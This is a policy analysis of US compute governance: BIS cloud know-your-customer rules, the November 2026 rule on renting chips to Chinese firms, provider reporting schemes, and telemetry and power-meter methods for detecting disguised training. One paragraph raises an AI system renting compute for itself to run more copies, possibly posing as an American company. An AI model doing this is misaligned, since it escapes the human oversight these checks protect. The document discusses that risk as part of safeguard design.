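Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of that year and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop it. BIS did not finish the rule before the change of president. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. The rule was probably still unfinished, and therefore not binding, in January 2026, when a draft House bill would have required the Commerce Department to write regulations for much the same checks. The department has since taken a different approach to access to AI chips by issuing an interim final rule, which Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

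The basic identity checks would be easier to revive than the rest of the proposal because they come from Trump's own 2021 order. BIS also has a full draft and public comments to work from. The training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded. BIS would probably want a new presidential instruction before finalizing those parts, and the training reports are the part most useful for compute governance.

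Members of Congress have tried to close the gap through legislation. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369–22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A separate draft bill by Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, dated one day earlier, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to issue rules requiring cloud providers to verify all foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, 2026). Providers would also have had to alert US intelligence and cybersecurity agencies when a user had ties to a "specified foreign entity", a tax-law term that covers companies linked to adversaries such as China. The department would have had to bar such customers if it found them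 using the service for malicious cyber activity. The draft's stated aim was to find out who was training AI models, but it contained no requirement to report training runs.

By June, the duty had apparently been replaced with permission to report. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, describes a bill that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Current law generally stops companies from giving customers' records to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which was introduced on June 30 and sent to the Judiciary Committee, likewise lists the bill's purpose as creating exceptions for notifications to the government.

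Some descriptions of the bill did not reflect the change. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), its Republican co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, still said it would require companies to verify users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also described mandatory checks, probably because the January draft was still circulating. The official title describes the bill more accurately. Legal protection for companies that report would be useful, but a provider that never checks who its customers are will have little to report. The 2024 rule might have needed similar protection, since its training reports would contain customers' records.

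### Objections and replies

Privacy worries are strongest abroad. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Many Europeans also remember Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance. Egan and Heim reply that providers can run the checks with billing and identity information, without looking at customers' code or data. This is a good defense of their own scheme but less convincing for the BIS rule, which would require providers to collect login records from every foreign customer and would give the US government details of foreign developers' security breaches. However, the rule would leave ordinary customers' records with the provider and require safeguards against unauthorized access.

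Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. US cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. Allies would find this easier to accept, but they would have to negotiate it first, which Allison and Triolo call a "long diplomatic grind".

The cost of bank compliance explains much of the industry's concern. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect far lower costs for compute because few customers would cross their threshold and because contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team that already wants to know who is paying. The BIS rule has no such threshold for identity checks, so BIS could not count on a small number of customers to keep costs down. Davis Wright Tremaine reports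 that the Commerce Department believed many providers were already taking many of the required steps, but the department still asked them what the rest would cost.

Customers who dislike the checks could move to a foreign cloud. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive business away by acting alone, and they propose an international body modeled on the one that sets standards against money laundering. In the meantime, they rely on US companies' strong market position. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. A small business can still easily move its website to Alibaba, but a developer that needs 100,000 advanced chips in one cluster has few alternatives. Applying the checks only above a high threshold would therefore drive away fewer customers than applying them to everyone. Neither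 approach would cover foreign companies that own advanced chips and rent them out, unless they were reselling a US provider's service.

A determined buyer could hide behind a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped this would become harder in January 2024, when a federal rule was due to start requiring companies registered in the United States to disclose who controls them. The Treasury Department exempted domestic companies from that rule in March 2025, so it now does little to address the problem. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials could investigate customers individually, which is still feasible because so few rent compute on this scale. BIS's proposal would help by making providers look for the people behind a company, but a front man with genuine documents could still pass the check.

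Buyers can also split their orders among providers, as bank customers have split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare customer lists, perhaps with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they share. Antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. BIS's proposal would let providers share threat information with each other but would not require them to pool their customers' compute totals.

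The omission of domestic customers is harder to defend now than it was in 2024, when US developers still had their own reporting duty. The emergency powers behind the rule cover only dealings with a foreign interest. If BIS finalized its cloud proposal unchanged, a provider would have to report a Paris company renting 100,000 H100s to train a model, but not a Texas company renting the same chips.

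Egan and Heim point out in a footnote that an AI system might try to rent compute for itself, for instance to run more copies, and that identity checks could ensure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. The exemption also weakens this safeguard, because a system posing as an American company would avoid the full checks if the provider accepted its claim to be a US person.

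## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Even a finished cloud rule would not have covered foreign companies that own advanced chips and rent them to Chinese developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets these companies. It requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center that does a lot of business with companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

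BIS had created this gap. In 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, anyone selling advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China has needed a license, wherever the chips are going, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) explains. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips in a Malaysian company's data center.

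The new rule narrows the old position on cloud services. It requires a license to move or use a chip, depending on who the data center's customers are. Chips are physical goods that BIS clearly has the power to control, so it could act without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill passed by the House that would give it explicit power over remote access.

### When a license is necessary

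An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an embargoed country. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The data center can be anywhere abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described the rule as restricting shipments to data centers in embargoed countries.

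Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the seller needs a license. Going by the description of the rule in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), none of the following arrangements would avoid it:

- The Shenzhen company rents through a subsidiary in Tokyo or through a reseller. Its headquarters still counts, and so does indirect access.
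- It rents 500 chips in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka, at sites that share work and data as a single system. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers.
- It starts with 700 chips, about 11 million TPP, and expands to 1,000 a year later. The Japanese company then needs a license itself, because it has changed how it uses the chips. This applies even if it bought them second-hand.
- The chips arrive inside foreign-made servers. Export law usually exempts foreign goods with only a little US content, but this rule has no such exemption.

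BIS's wording appears to cover every advanced chip bound for that data center, including the 4,000 meant for other customers, so one large Chinese customer could hold up an operator's whole supply. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing power for customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Because the chips are already in place, BIS has most influence over operators that want to buy more, such as companies that need every new generation of Nvidia chips. A company that has finished buying has much less reason to comply.

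BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, and a large social media company may well want them for both purposes. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

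The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the United States. It regulates exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it wouldn't cover an American company that buys chips for a data center in Virginia. If that company rents 100,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen, the main federal measure designed to reveal the arrangement is the cloud proposal, which is still unfinished.

### Who crosses the threshold

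An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, or about 300 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast. Unlike a threshold for a training run, this limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer rents it. Renting 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, but renting 700 for ten years does not.

| Training run | Time on 760 H100s at 40% utilization |
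|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (the 2023 order's threshold for biological models) | 4 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 38 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | Just over 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP (the 2023 order's main threshold) | Just over 10 years |

A company that stays below the limit at a single site cannot realistically train a frontier model there. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, more than 40 times the limit. BIS could have set the limit much higher and still covered every run of that size.

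The low threshold covers many companies that will never train a model close to the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $13 million, which a carmaker or a bank could easily spend. BIS wants to control both training and running advanced models, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Tokyo only to run a model that answers its customers' questions is also above the limit.

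A good argument for setting the limit this low is that it makes splitting a training run impractical. To gather 32,000 H100s without a license, a developer would need 43 separate data centers, each just below the threshold. Training one model across them would require fast links and constant exchange of data, so they would probably count as linked data centers under the rule.

Other work is much easier to split across sites. A developer could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and use all 7,000 to run small experiments, serve customers or generate training data, and none of the rentals would need a license. This is a significant gap if experiments are the main limit on AI progress, as some forecasters think they will be once AI automates research. The rule also does little about dangerous models that take little compute. A cluster at the limit could train a biological model of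 10^23 operations in only four days.

The rule is less clear about how the threshold applies to an operator with several Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If BIS adds up the customers' computing power, an operator could reach the limit by renting 80 chips to each of ten customers, even though none of them could train a large model.

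### What operators have to know

The license requirement depends on what an exporter or operator knows, but a company cannot protect itself by not asking. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from those countries must identify their end users.

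In practice, BIS has created a know-your-customer duty for foreign data centers. An operator must trace each large customer to its ultimate parent, find out who is behind any reseller, and add up computing power across linked sites. It must also repeat these checks, because a customer can expand, change owners or move its headquarters after signing.

The license requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, which may not be where its owners are. If a startup's founders in Beijing move its headquarters and parent company to Singapore, an operator that checks ownership will find the Chinese connection, but the startup might still be able to rent as much as it likes. BIS could argue that the real headquarters never moved, and the operator would have to judge how strong that argument was.

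The seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. If a shell company with convincing documents deceives both the seller and the operator, probably neither has broken the license requirement. The rule works best on established companies with records and reputations to protect, and it gives careless companies a reason to check. If an operator deliberately helps a Chinese customer hide, BIS can address that only by investigating.

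### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Besides the rule on customers, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. This requirement applies no matter who will rent the chips, so BIS can ask about a data center's customers before the chips arrive. It is also easier to enforce than the rule on customers, because an exporter always knows which country it is shipping to.

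Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the country license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If Microsoft expands in Malaysia, BIS should therefore get regular information about the chips going there, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a license. The exclusion applies only to the country license, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a license for a data center that served Chinese companies above the threshold.

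These requirements are far narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which they replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security published that rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. Companies had 120 days, until mid-May, to comply.

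They never had to, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the controls on model weights.

The long wait gave exporters reason to wonder whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the 2023 restriction on companies with Chinese headquarters, which the Diffusion Rule had moved into a different part of the regulations. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not make clear until May 31, 2026 that exporters still needed those licenses. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had until further notice, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it did not define the term.

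A government can quickly announce that it won't enforce a rule, but this case shows that doing so can leave companies unsure for a year about which parts still apply. A government that needs to act quickly would do better to immediately repeal the parts it doesn't want and restate the ones it intends to keep.

### Selling H200s to China

Ten months before it restricted rentals, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to export some powerful chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, covers Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licenses to export these chips to China and Macau. It now reviews each application individually if the exporter meets several conditions.

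Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory has to confirm what the chips can do before they leave the country. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch. The exporter also has to show that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity away from chips for US customers.

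The buyer must also have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The Federal Register text requires the applicant to give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. BIS thus used sales licenses to get some of the customer information it had failed to get through a general rule on cloud companies. This method can work quickly because a buyer that refuses the conditions does not get the chips. But it covers only chips sold under these licenses, and BIS depends on the applicant for the list.

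The two policies are hard to reconcile. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed. If Nvidia shipped 200,000 H200s to US customers, the cap would allow up to 100,000 for China and Macau, enough for a 10^26 run in 29 days. But a data center in Japan needs a license to serve a Chinese company with 800 chips of the same speed. BIS could respond that it reviews both kinds of license application case by case and can refuse either. In that case, China's access to compute depends much more on which licenses the administration grants than on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

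### Objections and doubts about enforcement

The rule's clearest advantage is how quickly it took effect. BIS put it on public display on November 16, and it became binding three days later. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the public comment period. The two AI rules that BIS proposed in 2024 went through public comment first, and neither took effect before the change of president. The new rule still took time to prepare. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) described the plan at the end of August and noted that it might create extra compliance work for cloud providers in Southeast Asia.

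Companies are raising their objections after BIS has already issued the rule. Comments close on January 19, 2027, so BIS will have 29 days to consider them before existing services need licenses. Gonzalez (2026) covered the rule on December 3, before either date, in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers to be key issues. It also thinks BIS makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule existed. Those operators can argue that they relied on BIS's own position that cloud services were not exports. That argument is a strong defense of their past rentals, but it does little to justify letting them continue indefinitely.

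The compliance burden will probably be heaviest for smaller operators, which have few lawyers and may need BIS to explain what counts as adequate checking. A week before the rule appeared, Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. BIS must now answer exporters' questions and decide on their licenses, so it has to interpret a text that other officials wrote.

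The Megaspeed case is a reason to doubt that BIS will enforce the rule quickly. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, which is the business the rule targets. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

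An investigation that takes two years is too slow if the most important training runs happen in 2027. The rule may speed up future cases, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that chips physically reached China. They would only have to prove that chips were rented to a Chinese company on a large scale without the necessary license. But investigators would still need records from a foreign data center, and visiting it requires the host government's cooperation.

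BIS has tried to encourage that cooperation by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's ministries responded that they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. They also said they were consulting companies about the effect on business.

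Politics in Washington could weaken enforcement more than any foreign government does. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the dispute. He made the remark on the day BIS announced the rule, as he was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Since the rule sets no presumption against granting licenses, the administration could relax it during trade talks by approving more applications, without amending it.

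## Reporting through the largest cloud companies

The November rule mainly concerns who rents the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies also check what their largest customers, foreign or American, do with the chips. Cloud companies could start quickly because they already keep much of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. The duty would cover any company with enough chips for frontier AI, even if it uses them only for internal work, so it would include Meta, which has no cloud business.

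### Four roles for a cloud company

As a securer, a cloud company protects its buildings, its networks and its customers' models from theft. Heim and colleagues think that today's standard measures can stop opportunists but almost certainly not well-funded government hackers. As a record-keeper, the company stores data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their activity matches what they have told the regulator. As an enforcer, it refuses, slows or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

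Blocking one particular model is harder than closing an account, because a company normally can't see which model a customer is running.

A cloud company could keep most of its records to itself and report only large training runs or suspected violations to the government. This would protect customers' privacy but give the company considerable discretion over what officials learn.

The scheme's legal basis is weaker than its technical basis, especially for domestic customers. Heim and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act does not set up continuing reports or a way to check them, and they expect a full scheme to need new legislation. While the act remains in force, BIS could still survey the largest chip owners once about their clusters and biggest customers, as it surveyed developers in January 2024. Privacy law might limit what the companies could say about those customers.

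### From an order to a report

Before any customer arrives, the provider lists which of its hardware setups could train a frontier model efficiently, runs or simulates known workloads on each, and records the signals they produce. It uses these signals to set thresholds or train software to recognize each kind of workload. Suppose a US developer then orders 100,000 H100s for 30 days.

1. The provider verifies the developer's identity.
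2. The developer declares what it will use the chips for.
3. The provider works out how much compute the order could supply. At 40% utilization, it comes to about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to flag the order before any training starts.
4. While the chips run, the provider's software compares their activity with the declaration. If the two don't match, or the software is unsure, employees look into it.
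5. The provider reports the run if the law requires it, and refers the developer to the regulator if the declaration looks false.

The provider could also withhold the chips until the developer proved it had notified the government. This would give officials a chance to act before training began, which neither of BIS's 2024 proposals guaranteed.

The calculation in step 3 gives only an upper limit. The developer might use its 10^26 FLOP for hundreds of small experiments, and a duty to report single large runs would not apply to those. Counters on the chips can show how much work the chips actually did, but the provider also needs to know which chips worked together and on what.

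Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of computation as well as the total, because a developer might move a run from one cloud to another. If it trained for ten days on each of three clouds, with 100,000 H100s each time, each provider would see only about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the speed would still show that the customer was working at frontier scale. Speed is less useful as a signal if the developer uses several clouds at once, with a smaller cluster on each. Providers would then have to share data, and each would have to recognize its part of the work as training.

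### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings on the information available.

| Information | What it shows | Do providers have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
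| Cluster data: power draw, traffic between machines | Which chips work together, and how hard | Yes | Yes, but probably at the cost of slower work |
| Machine data: use of each chip and its memory | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | Some do | Yes, but probably at the cost of slower work |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is learning | No | The provider does not look |

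A frontier training run should stand out in this data. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. But the provider can't tell what the model is learning, so a small but dangerous biological model could look like many harmless projects. Some recent chips, including the H100, have protected areas that might let a customer prove facts about its training data without revealing the data. Developers have not yet fully tested this method in commercial use.

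### Telling training from other work

The studies available to Heim and colleagues in 2024, including one with 95% accuracy, mostly used workloads that nobody had tried to disguise. Heim and colleagues warned that real customers' workloads vary much more. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three experiments in 2026 tested ways to detect disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and built software to distinguish training from all other work, including inference (running a finished model). The software was right 98.2% of the time. It mistook other work for training about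 3% of the time, so a provider that checked 1,000 non-training workloads once each would wrongly flag about 30.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the software to catch them. They slowed chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining and mixed training into inference. After being retrained on a disguise, the software caught it every time. When the type of disguise was new, it caught about 92% of disguised work on average. The disguises were hardest to catch when the evader had full knowledge of an earlier version of the software. One such evader ran its own copy and trained only while the copy detected little sign of training. Even after retraining on similar tricks, the software caught only 43–87% of these cases.

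Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the software caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because frontier training uses many chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight. Rahman and Tajdari also point out that disguise has a physical limit, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. An evader can spread out this extra work but not remove it.

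The method depends on accurate readings. A customer that rents chips normally can't alter the readings, but a company that owns its chips can report false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

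After learning from other disguises, the software caught three of four new ones at least 99% of the time. The fourth hid small model updates among long stretches of inference, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a chip updates a model, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. If a large cluster lost as much speed, a 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days. A developer with many users might lose less, since it could hide training among inference it had to run anyway.

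Fitting probes to 100,000 chips would be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one meter on a building's power supply could detect training instead. In large training runs, chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. It raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods when the building was mainly running inference. A day has 288 such periods, so inspectors who acted on every alarm would visit an honest site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence over time, which cuts the false alarm rate to roughly 0.1% for a whole day.

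They tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work between exchanges hid much training. The strongest version of this disguise hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still caught 87% of runs within a day. Almost all the remaining runs would have escaped detection however long the meter ran. In a small test, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same quality. The meter can also raise false alarms over other work with a similar rhythm, and it would probably miss training that did not keep the chips synchronized.

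No one has yet tried the meter method on a real AI data center, but there is evidence that training and inference draw power differently at that scale. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which synchronized peaks left only about 3% of power capacity spare during training, compared with about 21% during inference.

Ansari warns that training and inference could start to look more alike as models do more computation while answering. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because a model generates many answers between updates. Heim and colleagues claimed only that providers could probably recognize large-scale inference and the main, large-scale stage of training. A reporting duty that starts soon should therefore rely mainly on billing records. Providers could report every order big enough for a run above the threshold,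 and use the software to decide which customers' declarations to investigate.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

A reporting requirement on a few companies could cover most of the world's AI chips because ownership is so concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest US hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centers), together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

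*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because the total matches the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

On these figures, a reporting duty on the five largest owners would cover about 14.3 million H100-equivalents and miss 5.9 million. Of the missed compute, about 1.4 million belongs to other companies that Epoch AI has identified, 1.1 million to Chinese companies, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The 5.9 million would be enough for 58 clusters of 100,000 H100s, though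 many of these chips are scattered among small owners.

The estimates rely on company accounts and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China. They are also going out of date, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that growth continued through 2026, most of the world's AI compute that December would have been sold after the ownership figures end.

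The five companies' share may not keep rising. They accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, but Epoch AI notes that other customers led the growth. Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. A law that named only these five companies would soon be out of date, so it would be better for the law to cover every company that owns more than a set amount of compute.

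### When the provider is also the developer

A cloud company's report is most useful when officials can check it against a separate report from the AI developer, which isn't possible when the same company owns both the chips and the AI lab. The table below uses median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and supplier information from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The last column assumes that only the five largest chip owners must report.

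| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips | Who would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Microsoft and Oracle |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Google, on its own lab |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Meta, mostly on its own lab |
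| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Nobody |

Together, these developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of the world's total. The duty would cover up to 90% of that compute, compared with 71% of all chips. But Google and Meta would be reporting on their own labs for about 42% of the developers' compute, and outside suppliers would report on at most 48%. Epoch AI is quite uncertain how much compute Google and Meta give their labs, and across its ranges the self-reported share would run from about 30% to 55%.

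Outside suppliers may not be independent either. Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's close financial ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, which the Federal Trade Commission began investigating in January 2024. A supplier that profits from a developer's progress has a reason to help it hide a run that a regulator might delay.

Google has the opposite conflict with Anthropic, because it supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it through DeepMind. Anthropic would be reluctant to tell Google what it planned to train. Anthropic could instead send its declaration straight to the regulator, and Google could supply only the usage records. Allison and Triolo suggest a similar arrangement for foreign developers.

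Spot checks and a whistleblower scheme are the quickest of the remedies that Heim and colleagues propose. Hiding a run on 100,000 chips would probably require many employees to stay silent, so protecting and rewarding those who speak up could be effective. Heim and colleagues also suggest a registry of chip sales and transfers, which would reveal a cluster that a company had left out of its reports, but not what the company had done with the chips. A registry based only on Nvidia's sales would miss most of Google's compute, since Google's own chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Officials would also need delivery records from Broadcom, which supplies those chips to Google.

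Other remedies would change the companies themselves. The government could license compute providers, make access to advanced chips depend on honest reporting, require providers to be more independent of developers, or use antitrust law to limit their partnerships. These measures would address the cause of the conflict of interest more directly, but they would probably take years of legislation and lawsuits. Even if partnerships were banned, Google would still be reporting on DeepMind, which is part of the same company.

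Chip readings can't show whether a data center's owner is secretly training a model, because the owner could replay readings from ordinary inference during the training. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need protected readings, signed data and monitoring software that the owner could not replace. A regulator could avoid the problem by putting its own meter on the power supply. This requires no new chips, so inspectors could add the meter to existing buildings. They should first test it in a data center whose owner is willing to run both training and inference, since a false alarm could lead to an accusation against one of the world's largest companies.

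## Finding large data centers by satellite, permits and power use

Officials can only meter data centers they know about. Chip owners' reports would identify most of the large ones, but a company could leave out a site it wanted to hide, and a foreign government might not report at all. However, frontier training needs so much equipment that the buildings are easy to see in satellite images, which anyone can buy. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and company documents in a public catalogue of the largest AI data centers.

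By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts (GW), a measure Epoch AI calls IT power. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used 2025 figures, now out of date, to put its coverage at 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. New entries are arriving quickly, since Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed only 75 sites on August 4, 2026.

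Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that the catalogue deliberately leaves out most sites that will have less than about 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power when complete and most sites that opened before 2024, which accounts for some of the missing compute. A government with its own satellites and access to confidential records could probably find much more compute.

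### From a news story to a chip count

The search usually starts with a written source such as a company announcement, a local news story or a social media post. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. Its analysts searched free satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

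A modern AI data center has cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free satellite images can show cleared land and new roofs, but counting cooling fans requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, which a government can afford.

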